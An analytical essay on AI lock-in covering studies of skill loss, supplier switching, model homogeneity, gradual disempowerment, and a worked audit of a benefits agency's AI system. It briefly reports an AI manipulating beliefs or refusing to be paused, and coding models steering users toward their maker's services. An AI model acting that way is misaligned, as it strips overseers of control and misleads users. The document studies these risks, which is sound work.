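### Losing a skill

AI could remove an option most directly by letting people forget how to do without it. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper, *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, that excessive reliance on AI makes people less skilled and less able to function independently. They expect the harm to show when a system fails or a hostile country cuts off access, and they describe how it could spread from individuals to national infrastructure. They base their argument on scenarios, but other researchers have tested whether relying on AI makes people less skilled.

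Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group could use an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The other two experiments had a similar design.

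| Task | People recruited | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, with an initial test | 667 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an AI assistant could pass that filter by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points, which is the better estimate of the effect on fractions.

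How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had it said they mostly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 percent of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the group without AI. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so something else about them might explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also cite Bastani and colleagues (2025), who found that high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them did less damage.

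These experiments come closest of all the evidence on AI and lock-in to showing that people have fewer options, because the researchers tested what people could do after taking the system away. In Cote's terms, solving fractions unaided became a less accessible option, although someone who keeps the assistant has gained an easier way to solve them. But the effect appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and the test followed immediately, so nobody knows whether it would last until the next day. Some participants may also have been less willing to try, rather than less able. In the first experiment, 20 percent of the AI group's final answers were skips, compared with 11 percent in the other group, and skipping carried no penalty.

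Some researchers doubt that losing a skill matters if a machine does the job. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not consider sailors disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A measure of options would record both that these sailors can find their way more easily than before and that they have no other method if the satellites fail. How much that loss matters depends on how likely a failure is and whether anyone aboard can still navigate by the stars, so Kim and colleagues' concern is stronger for a whole navy than for one yacht.

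### Why sensible people might stop checking

A group can become dependent on AI even if each member behaves sensibly. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses game theory to show how. People who hand a task to an AI system can trust the result or spend effort verifying it. Skipping the check may be the best choice for each person, even as the shared knowledge everyone relies on gets worse.

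In an invented example, ten doctors share patient records that an AI system drafts. Checking drafts takes a doctor 4 units of effort and makes the records more reliable, which is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. If everyone checks, each doctor gains 10 − 4 = 6. A doctor who stops while the others continue gains 9, so each is tempted to stop. If they all stop, each gains nothing, and a doctor who starts again alone gets 1 − 4 = −3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best individual choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

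Any doctor could check a draft tomorrow, so none has lost an option, although Hila calls the outcome "sociotechnical lock-in". Like Cohen's workers, the doctors lack a way to change course together. The outcome is also reversible on Hila's account. Doctors who caught several bad errors might start checking again, and a hospital rule requiring checks could change everyone's behaviour at once. The model contains no data on whether real workplaces behave like this, and it would not apply where a doctor bears most of the consequences of her own unchecked mistakes.

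### Handing over personal decisions

People can also hand over decisions they are still able to make. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

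Severe risks were rare. The most common, that Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of conversations about software. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and appeared to send them unchanged.

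The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

Reporting the ratings as decimals makes them look more certain than they are. In the researchers' comparison, more than 95 percent of the AI model's ratings were within one level of people's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

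Sharma and colleagues measure something closer to autonomy, so their study doesn't show that people have fewer options or make less varied choices. They deliberately set aside how many options people have, so by their definition even a prisoner can be empowered within the limits of prison. A measure of options can miss changes in autonomy, as it did with the saver who absorbed her software's attitude to risk. Users also gave the riskier conversations more approval than average, so a company that tracked only satisfaction could make the problem worse.

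Moderate and severe risks appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. The researchers do not know why, and the people sending feedback may have changed over that period.

### Changing suppliers

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains how businesses that build products on an AI model can find it harder to leave the model's supplier even while prices fall. Each supplier has its own format for letting a model operate other software, so a customer who leaves has to rewrite those connections. A shared standard called the Model Context Protocol reduces this work, but suppliers increasingly also store a customer's documents and the system's memory of past work, which are harder to move.

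Part of the cost of switching AI suppliers is easy to measure. A supplier that has already processed a long conversation can store the result and charge much less to continue it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured how much time this storage saves, using a small model on a laptop. With a history of about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a reply took 48 seconds if the model had to reread everything and 0.2 seconds if it had stored the work. They also found that sending a 10,000-token history to a new supplier cost 1,225 percent more than continuing with the old one.

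The amounts are tiny. At $2 per million tokens, the new supplier would charge 2 cents to read the history, compared with about 0.15 cents at the old one. The difference is a lost discount for stored work rather than a penalty for leaving, and the new supplier can store the history too. The bill could matter to a company with millions of long conversations, but a single user would hardly notice it. Getting the history out of the old system in a usable form may be a bigger obstacle.

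Market data are harder to interpret. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many suppliers' models. From May to September 2025, about 80 percent of tokens went through closed models, which only their owners can run. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well. The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs. But switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so many customers may have thought the better models were worth the money. The paper also reports that at least one firm, a startup called Lindy, was able to move all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

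An AI system can also influence which suppliers its users come to depend on. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examined coding models that write several files for a project. It recorded how often the first file used services affiliated with the model's maker, and how much the later files in those projects kept using them.

| Model | First file used affiliated services | Affiliated share in later files |
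|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 51% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 41% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 59% |

Two other models, from Alibaba and IBM, chose affiliated services in fewer than 5 percent of first files. A careful human programmer would also avoid mixing suppliers within a project, so the last column is weak evidence of bias. It still shows how an early choice can carry through a project, as in Arthur's model. The programmer has the same options when the first file appears, but after a year of building on it, they may have to rewrite a lot of code to change suppliers, and they may not know there was a choice if they never looked at that file.

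None of this shows that customers can no longer leave. According to the available figures, the cost of moving ranges from trivial to substantial, depending on what the customer has stored.

### Similar answers from different models

Having many suppliers adds little variety if they all give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

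A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than that. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better comparison by taking pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

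Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied people's own metaphors are. The models' metaphors might therefore be less varied than people's, or just as repetitive.

Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 percent of the answers the researchers could classify. That share fell to about 35 percent when they reworded the request, asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and more answers became too obscure to classify.

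These results suggest that answers are less varied, but the options open to people are largely unchanged. A user can still get another metaphor by asking differently or writing one without AI, but has to know that the first answer is a common one. The European browser screen showed how much difference it can make when people see alternatives that were always available. A person who consults five models and expects five independent suggestions overestimates the variety on offer, as would an evaluator who counted suppliers.

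### Beliefs that feed on themselves

Similar answers would matter more if people adopted them and later models learned from those people. Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop. In the model, each person collects evidence about some unknown quantity and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which people treat as new evidence even though it already includes their own beliefs.

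Let *N* − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the system's. One unit of evidence from one person adds λ₁ to the system's confidence, which then adds λ₁λ₂ to each person's confidence. Across everyone, this adds up to (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this total is more than 1, old evidence grows with every pass until it outweighs anything new, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the total is exactly 1. With both at 0.2, one unit becomes 4 after one pass and 16 after two.

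Whether the threshold is easy to cross depends on how the system combines beliefs. If it averages them, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, the total equals λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the system more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside information could break the loop.

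They next simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority, using the same small language model to play both the people and the authority. Opinions on four political and social questions converged on extreme positions. This shows that the loop can work in principle, but copies of one model may agree with each other far more readily than people would.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They placed the ideas on a tree of related concepts and measured the distance between them. Variety took a downward turn at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version.

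Over the whole period, though, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check whether the drops were only due to a change in who was using the models. All six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might, for example, have led people to use it for the tasks it did better.

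At most, this shows that users made less varied choices while their options stayed the same. They could still type whatever they liked the day after a switch, and nobody tested whether they had become harder to persuade. To show lock-in as Qiu and colleagues define it, researchers would have to give people good evidence against a belief they had formed with an AI system and find that they could hardly revise it.

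### Political control that could last

The most serious claims about lock-in concern who governs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that, with enough investment, it will be feasible to build institutions out of AGI that faithfully pursue almost any set of values. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set one up and let it defend itself, it could continue for millions of years. They mostly claim that this is possible, and say little about whether anyone would want to do it. Later generations who disagreed with the institution would have lost the option of replacing it, so this would be lock-in even in the strict sense.

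MacAskill considers a wider range of outcomes in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's summary lists mechanisms including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, and the first immortal beings. MacAskill is not very confident that these will occur, but thinks them fairly likely within our lifetimes. He uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the idea that a group might hold power just long enough to gain a more durable way to keep it.

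Some of these mechanisms would influence the future without locking it in. In another summary of the argument, MacAskill imagines people dividing up star systems and later trading them. The first division would affect who ended up with what, but the owners could change it, so this is path dependence without lock-in. A reader objected to the claim that people's ability to modify themselves would make the future more stable, since it could just as well speed up change. MacAskill's argument depends on people using this ability to keep their values from changing, and others might use it to experiment.

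People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will outcompete people in the economy, culture and government. They expect institutions to respond less to people as they need them less, until the change is effectively irreversible. RAND's counts of decisive coalitions would detect this only if AI systems gained formal votes.

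In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks such forecasts leave out how societies react to technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of control worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812, and as the Writers Guild of America did by demanding rules on AI in 2023. People who feel that a technology threatens their freedom may resist it for that reason alone. Countries with different institutions would also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

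The criticism is fair, but evidence that people will resist does not show that they will succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues can also partly answer the criticism, since they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. They could add that strikes work because employers need the strikers, and that automation would remove that need. Whether people keep control may therefore depend on whether they organise while their labour is still needed. Differences between countries would help only if they survived competition, and Hanson thinks competition is one of two ways values could stop changing.

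Jedlička's railway example is more encouraging. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible track gauges, each with its own engines and wagons, and most people would have called them entrenched. The Union's victory in the Civil War sped up their replacement by a single standard. Someone who studied only the cost of changing the track would not have predicted this.

Nobody can check a forecast about millions of years, but if people are losing the ability to change course, the signs should appear much sooner. When a union demands limits on AI or a city tries to stop using a system, researchers can record whether the attempt succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. If similar attempts failed more often or cost more each decade, that would be good evidence of lock-in. A fall in the number of attempts would be harder to interpret, since people might have stopped trying because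 they were content or because they expected to lose.

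## How could an AI system be assessed by its effect on options?

Before an organisation such as a union or a city adopts an AI system, an assessor could check whether the organisation could later give it up, and then repeat the check every year. This would be quicker than waiting for the organisation to try, but there is no standard way to do it. Moon and Boudreaux write that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking how people lose the capacity to make decisions. They point out that evaluations of AI cover what a system can do and how safe it is, but not how it changes human decision-making. To fill this gap, RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments or companies could run on each new model.

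An assessor would first have to decide whose options to examine, over what period and against which baseline. They would then decide how to list and group the options, what counts as accessible, and how much weight to give each person. Finally, they would need a test of whether anyone could reverse the change. The order matters because an assessor can't list options before knowing whose they are, or weigh gains against losses before knowing who gained and who lost.

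A hypothetical benefits agency shows how much depends on these choices. It receives 10,000 claims a month, all from people entitled to the money. About 8,000 of these people are comfortable online and 2,000 are not. Fifty caseworkers used to decide 200 claims each a month. The agency now buys an AI system from one supplier on a five-year contract, keeps ten caseworkers to approve the system's decisions, and closes its offices.

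### Whose options, and for how long?

The system can affect other groups' options as well as the claimants'. The agency may want to change supplier or go back to caseworkers, the elected government may want to change the benefit rules, and forty caseworkers have lost their jobs. A score averaged across all these groups would be hard to interpret, so the assessor should report on each one separately.

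An assessment after one year would probably understate how hard the system will be to leave later, because the ten remaining caseworkers still remember how to decide a claim and the companies that lost the bid are still in business. The assessor should therefore repeat the assessment a year before the contract ends, when the problems of leaving will be clearer and the agency will still have time to act.

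### Three baselines

Suppose that with the new system, 95 percent of online claimants receive the right payment within a month, but only 60 percent of offline claimants do, because they have to use an automated phone line and many hang up. The overall rate is 88 percent. The table compares these results with three baselines.

| Baseline | Online claimants | Offline claimants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
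| The year before: 80% for both groups | +15 points | −20 points | +8 points |
| No AI, and no replacements for caseworkers who leave: 50% for both groups | +45 points | +10 points | +38 points |
| The same AI system with one office kept open: 95% online, 85% offline | 0 | −25 points | −5 points |

The supplier would probably choose the second row, in which everybody gains. But a government that wanted the system could create that baseline itself by freezing recruitment first. The year before is the easiest baseline to measure, though using it may credit or blame the system for unrelated changes. While the agency can still change its plans, the most useful comparison is with the best alternative it could afford, which here means keeping an office open. The assessor should publish all three comparisons, because a reader who saw only one might not realise how much the result depends on the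 baseline.

### Listing and grouping the options

Before the change, every claimant could fill in a paper form, phone a caseworker or visit an office. Afterwards, online claimants could use a website, an app, a chatbot or an automated phone line, while offline claimants had only the phone line.

| How the assessor groups ways of claiming | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 3 | 3.4 |
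| By how people communicate: in writing, by voice or in person | 3 | 1.8 |
| By who decides: caseworkers or the AI system | 1 | 1 |

So the number of options rises, falls or stays the same depending on how they are grouped. To choose a grouping, the assessor could ask which options would fail together. If the system wrongly marks someone as a fraudster, the website, app, chatbot and phone line will all refuse them, so for that person they count as one option. Fifty caseworkers are less likely to all make the same mistake. If claimants had been able to ask for a second caseworker, the count in the last row would have fallen from 2 to 1. The assessor may also need to group options by how people communicate, to see whether someone who can't type or hear well has any way to claim.

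### Who can reach them, and who counts for how much?

The agency's records might not show the problem with the phone line. Suppose that 667 of the 2,000 offline claimants hang up, the other 1,333 finish the call, and 1,200 of those get the right payment on time. An assessor who looked only at completed claims would report a success rate of 90 percent instead of 60. To find the people who gave up, the assessor could make test calls or survey people who are entitled to the benefit but don't receive it.

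Compared with the year before, 1,200 more online claimants and 400 fewer offline claimants get the right payment each month. This is a net improvement if both groups count equally, and a net loss only if an offline claimant's loss counts more than three times as much as an online claimant's gain.

The comparison with keeping an office open is easier, since online claimants do equally well either way and 500 more offline claimants get the right payment. Closing the office is therefore no better for claimants overall, however the two groups are weighted. But keeping it open requires ten more caseworkers at $60,000 each, which comes to $600,000 a year, or $100 for each extra person who receives the right payment on time. The remaining question is whether that is worth paying, and people could reasonably disagree about it.

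### Could the agency leave its supplier?

An assessor should judge the quality of the current service separately from whether the agency can go back, because an agency could serve claimants very well with a system it could never leave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for civilisation as a whole, between how much influence people have at a given time and the probability that they will lose it for good.

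Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, uses "retained option value" to mean the practical alternatives that remain after committing to a technology. It depends on whether an alternative is technically, contractually and organisationally feasible, and unlike quasi-option value, it isn't a sum of money. Tran examined published indicators of countries' readiness for AI and found that they largely don't measure whether exit is feasible.

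The contract is the easiest part to check. In the EU, the Data Act gives customers of cloud computing and similar services a right to switch. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a supplier may require at most two months' notice and must then complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show 30 days is technically unfeasible. The old service must keep running until then, and the customer has at least another 30 days after the switch to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching. A planned exit should therefore take about three months, or nine in a difficult case, unless the customer asks for longer.

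These rights have gaps that matter to the agency. The ban on charges doesn't cover services built mainly for one customer, and a system designed around one country's benefit rules might count as one. Suppliers can also withhold trade secrets, so the agency would get its claim records back but perhaps not the model trained on them. It may even be unclear whether the Act applies. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes disputes over which online software the Act covers, and over whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only demand its data.

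A proposed amendment would expressly allow "proportionate" penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments had agreed a position on the wider package and would begin negotiations. Suppose the agency has a five-year contract at $3 million a year, and the penalty is half the remaining fees. Leaving after two years would cost $4.5 million, even though the switch itself was free.

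The technical work would remain. As Tran explains, a public service that changes cloud provider may have to rewrite its applications, move large amounts of data, replace the software that checks users' identities, rebuild customised models and retrain staff. The assessor could ask a rival supplier to take over a sample of 500 old claims and record how long it needs and how many it decides correctly. This test would cost money, but it would give stronger evidence than a promise in the contract that the data is portable.

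### Could it work without the system?

A right to switch over nine months won't help if the agency has to stop using the system tomorrow, perhaps because a court has found its decisions unlawful. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise and institutional knowledge. The agency could test this by having its ten caseworkers decide claims for a week without the system.

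At their old speed they would manage the equivalent of 2,000 claims a month, but suppose they manage only 1,200 because they are out of practice. About 1,000 claims a month are urgent, from people with no other money, so the agency could still pay those. But the backlog of other claims would grow by 8,800 a month. If hiring and training 40 caseworkers took six months, the backlog would reach 52,800, and the full team of 50 would then only just keep up with new claims.

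Keeping the office open would greatly increase the agency's emergency capacity, to 3,200 claims a month, because its ten caseworkers would already be deciding 2,000 a month unaided as part of their normal work. The $600,000 would therefore pay for the ability to go back to deciding claims without the AI system, as well as for 500 more correct payments a month.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical study of people's dependence on AI, supports regular practice of this kind. In its model, when the AI is highly capable, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without it preserves 92 percent more of their capability than the baseline. The office would decide the same share of claims without AI. The 92 percent figure comes from equations rather than data on caseworkers, so the agency should rely on its own trial. But the general idea has a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator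 recommends that pilots do more manual flying.

It may also matter who keeps the skill. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who improve by working unaided, lose skill by relying on AI, and tend to copy colleagues who do better. An expert's unaided work is worth 1, and experts adopt AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more. Once everybody relies on AI, they go back only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32, or 0.49 if they relearn twice as fast. This threshold doesn't depend on how quickly they lost their skill. A supplier that offered low prices for a while could therefore leave its customers dependent after prices returned to normal.

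In Lambiotte's model, average skill is a poor predictor of whether people will adopt AI or give it up. Suppose half the staff in each of two offices use AI, and the average skill in both offices is 0.5. In the first office, people working unaided have a skill of 0.9 and AI users have 0.1, while in the second everyone has 0.5. If AI-assisted work is worth 0.7, people in the first office will begin to give up AI and people in the second will adopt it. In a real agency, managers usually make that decision, so the model may not predict what happens. The example is still a reason for the assessor to record individual test results as well as the average.

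### What to record each year

The figures an agency already collects are of little use for assessing an AI system's effect on people's options. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that output and savings on wages can't show whether an organisation is losing its ability to do the work, because both improve either way. Figures on how widely people use AI have a similar weakness. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who use AI to write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote about gradual disempowerment, made it a research priority to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

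The agency could record how often its caseworkers override the system but, as with the town's councillors, a low rate is ambiguous. If the caseworkers overrule 100 of the 10,000 decisions each month, they might be catching every mistake or only a fifth of them. The forum post suggests testing reviewers by sending them cases that they ought to flag. If the assessor plants 50 wrong decisions and the caseworkers stop only 10, most real mistakes are probably getting through too. Someone must remove the planted errors before they affect a claimant.

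A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that this test would miss some problems. The assessor can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of. Staff may also spot a problem but keep quiet because they fear liability, or report it and get a slow response. The assessor should therefore also follow some real complaints from start to finish.

Time is easier to measure. Caseworkers who decided 200 claims a month had about 48 minutes for each, while a reviewer who has to approve 1,000 has less than ten. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) makes a related proposal for financial firms, to check whether a process becomes irreversible before a person has reviewed it in substance. At the agency, the assessor could count the payments that stopped before a caseworker had opened the file.

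These records would also make it harder to evade requirements for a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider such minimums, defined by who belongs to the decisive coalitions. The agency would meet a rule that a person must approve every decision even if its ten reviewers approved everything they saw.

### Unknown futures, gaming and value judgements

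Nobody can list the options people will have in thirty years, or those they would have had without a given technology, which is a serious objection to any assessment that claims to cover everything. But many unknown options depend on a few things that an assessor can examine today. Whatever benefits a government wants to pay in 2055, it will need usable records, people who understand the rules, and the authority to change them. The assessor could ask the agency to prepare an imaginary benefit for carers and time the work. If caseworkers could have started paying it in three weeks and the AI system's supplier needs five months, the government has lost some of its ability to change policy, whichever policy it later prefers.

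This test would miss options that only the new system makes possible. For example, the system might be able to calculate a benefit that varies daily with people's earnings, which would have been impractical for fifty caseworkers. The assessor should ask the supplier for examples and test some of them. Even then, the result will cover only the kinds of change that someone thought to try.

Another objection is that people will game any measure that affects their budgets or reputations. An agency judged on the number of ways to claim could add a second chatbot. If the target were an override rate, managers could tell reviewers to override one decision in fifty. They could also give their best caseworkers a month's warning of the trial without AI.

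AI systems could distort a measure as well. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system built to increase their measure of human power might manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it. The forum post gives a simpler reason not to use such measures as targets, which is that an AI doesn't give someone much power by handing them a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

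An outside assessor can make the assessment harder to game by choosing the trial week without notice, sending in test claimants and changing the planted errors each year. But results from changing tests are harder to compare over time, and an agency can't easily challenge a test it hasn't seen. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat some tests every year and vary the rest. The assessor should also avoid rewarding anyone for a single score.

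The remaining objection, that the results depend on contestable value judgements, is correct, as the tables for the agency show. Some people may not want what the measures score highly. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how much AI assistants support people's agency, acknowledges that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores. Similarly, a claimant might prefer one quick way to apply over five slow ones.

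Measures of wealth and welfare contain value judgements too, such as the choice of a discount rate. The assessor can find out which disagreements change the result. People who disagree about how much weight offline claimants deserve may reach opposite conclusions about whether the AI system was an improvement on the year before, but they should still agree that keeping an office open is better for claimants than closing it. If every plausible weighting and grouping leads to the same recommendation, nobody has to settle the philosophical dispute first. If not, the assessor should report the disagreement and leave the decision to whoever is accountable for it. A single index would hide the disagreement. Tran warns, for instance, against an index in which technical capability can make up for a lack of public accountability.

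### Options worth closing

When a country abolishes slavery, slave owners lose an option. Carter would say they lose some freedom, since he thinks even bad options add to it. Abolition will usually still increase the sum of everyone's options, because the people it frees gain so many. But the case for abolition shouldn't depend on that sum. If a million citizens each owned a small share of one enslaved person's labour, the total might be higher under slavery, which would only show that adding up options is the wrong way to decide the question.

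An assessor can record that such an option has closed and give its loss no weight. This exception should be narrow, or assessors could use it to disregard any option they disliked. It could sensibly be limited to options that consist of controlling other people or destroying what they need to live. The exception wouldn't cover Gauguin's decision to leave his family, which Wall thinks was wrong but still mattered to his autonomy.

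Options to cause a catastrophe are a clearer case, because using one could close almost every other option. Suppose a new AI system lets 100,000 people make a virus that could kill millions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10 percent in a year and 63 percent over ten years. A filter that blocks these requests would take away nothing most users want, but whoever runs it could also block other things, such as help with organising a protest. The assessor should therefore examine what the filter blocks today, who controls it, and whether users can appeal.

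People also give up options to make their promises believable. If the law forbids the agency to stop a payment before a caseworker has examined the file, officials lose an option, but claimants can sign a lease with less fear of suddenly losing their income. Countries can do the same. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that China might let the United States lead the development of superintelligent AI in return for credible commitments to share power and respect Chinese sovereignty. Those commitments would be worth little to China if the United States could drop them whenever it liked.

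### Commitments that expire

Binding promises can outlast the reasons for making them, and MacAskill thinks advanced AI could enforce some of them indefinitely. *Better Futures*, published by Forethought, proposes, among other ways to keep options open, that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. If AI greatly speeds up events, the period could instead end after computers have done a certain amount of work. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

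MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. The temporary nature of the first terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill admits that people might spend huge resources competing for influence when an agreement comes up for renewal. Another problem is that an expiry date keeps an option open only if somebody also maintains the alternative. The agency's contract expires after five years, but if the caseworkers have gone and no rival can take over, the agency will have to renew it on whatever terms the supplier offers.

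Trying to keep the future open permanently is also paradoxical. For example, a constitution might require every law to expire after 20 years. If that rule expires too, a later government can let it lapse and pass permanent laws. If it never expires, the people who wrote it have locked in one of their own values. But a permanent rule that lets each generation replace its laws closes far fewer options than most permanent rules would, so people who care about openness have a reason to accept it. They should still expect to disagree about which protections to make permanent. A ban on abolishing elections protects later voters' choices, while a ban on changing the voting system may protect only the parties that benefit from it.

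Forethought's other proposals are mostly meant to prevent any one group from gaining lasting control. MacAskill would have armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, to make it harder for one person to use the AI in a coup. He would also delay large-scale use of space resources, because a country or company that seized them first could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. These restrictions could start only when they became relevant, such as when the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

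The most ambitious proposal is to slow down the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. MacAskill recognises that the United States and China would each be tempted to race ahead while the other held back. He is still somewhat hopeful, because leaders in both countries have reasons to fear an economy that doubles every six months, and each would probably notice if the other cheated. Letting one country or project take a safe lead would also make it easier to slow down, but he warns that this could produce an autocracy. An autocracy could close more options than the slowdown kept open.

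Delay can also harm people. If the agency spent six more months studying the AI system before introducing it with an office, 1,300 fewer people a month, or 7,800 in total, would receive the right payment on time than if it had started at once. The agency has little reason to wait, because the office and its caseworkers would allow it to reverse the decision. Waiting may be worth much more when the first decision is likely to be permanent. That could be true of decisions about what rights AI systems should have and how to divide the resources of space, which MacAskill thinks we don't yet know enough to make.
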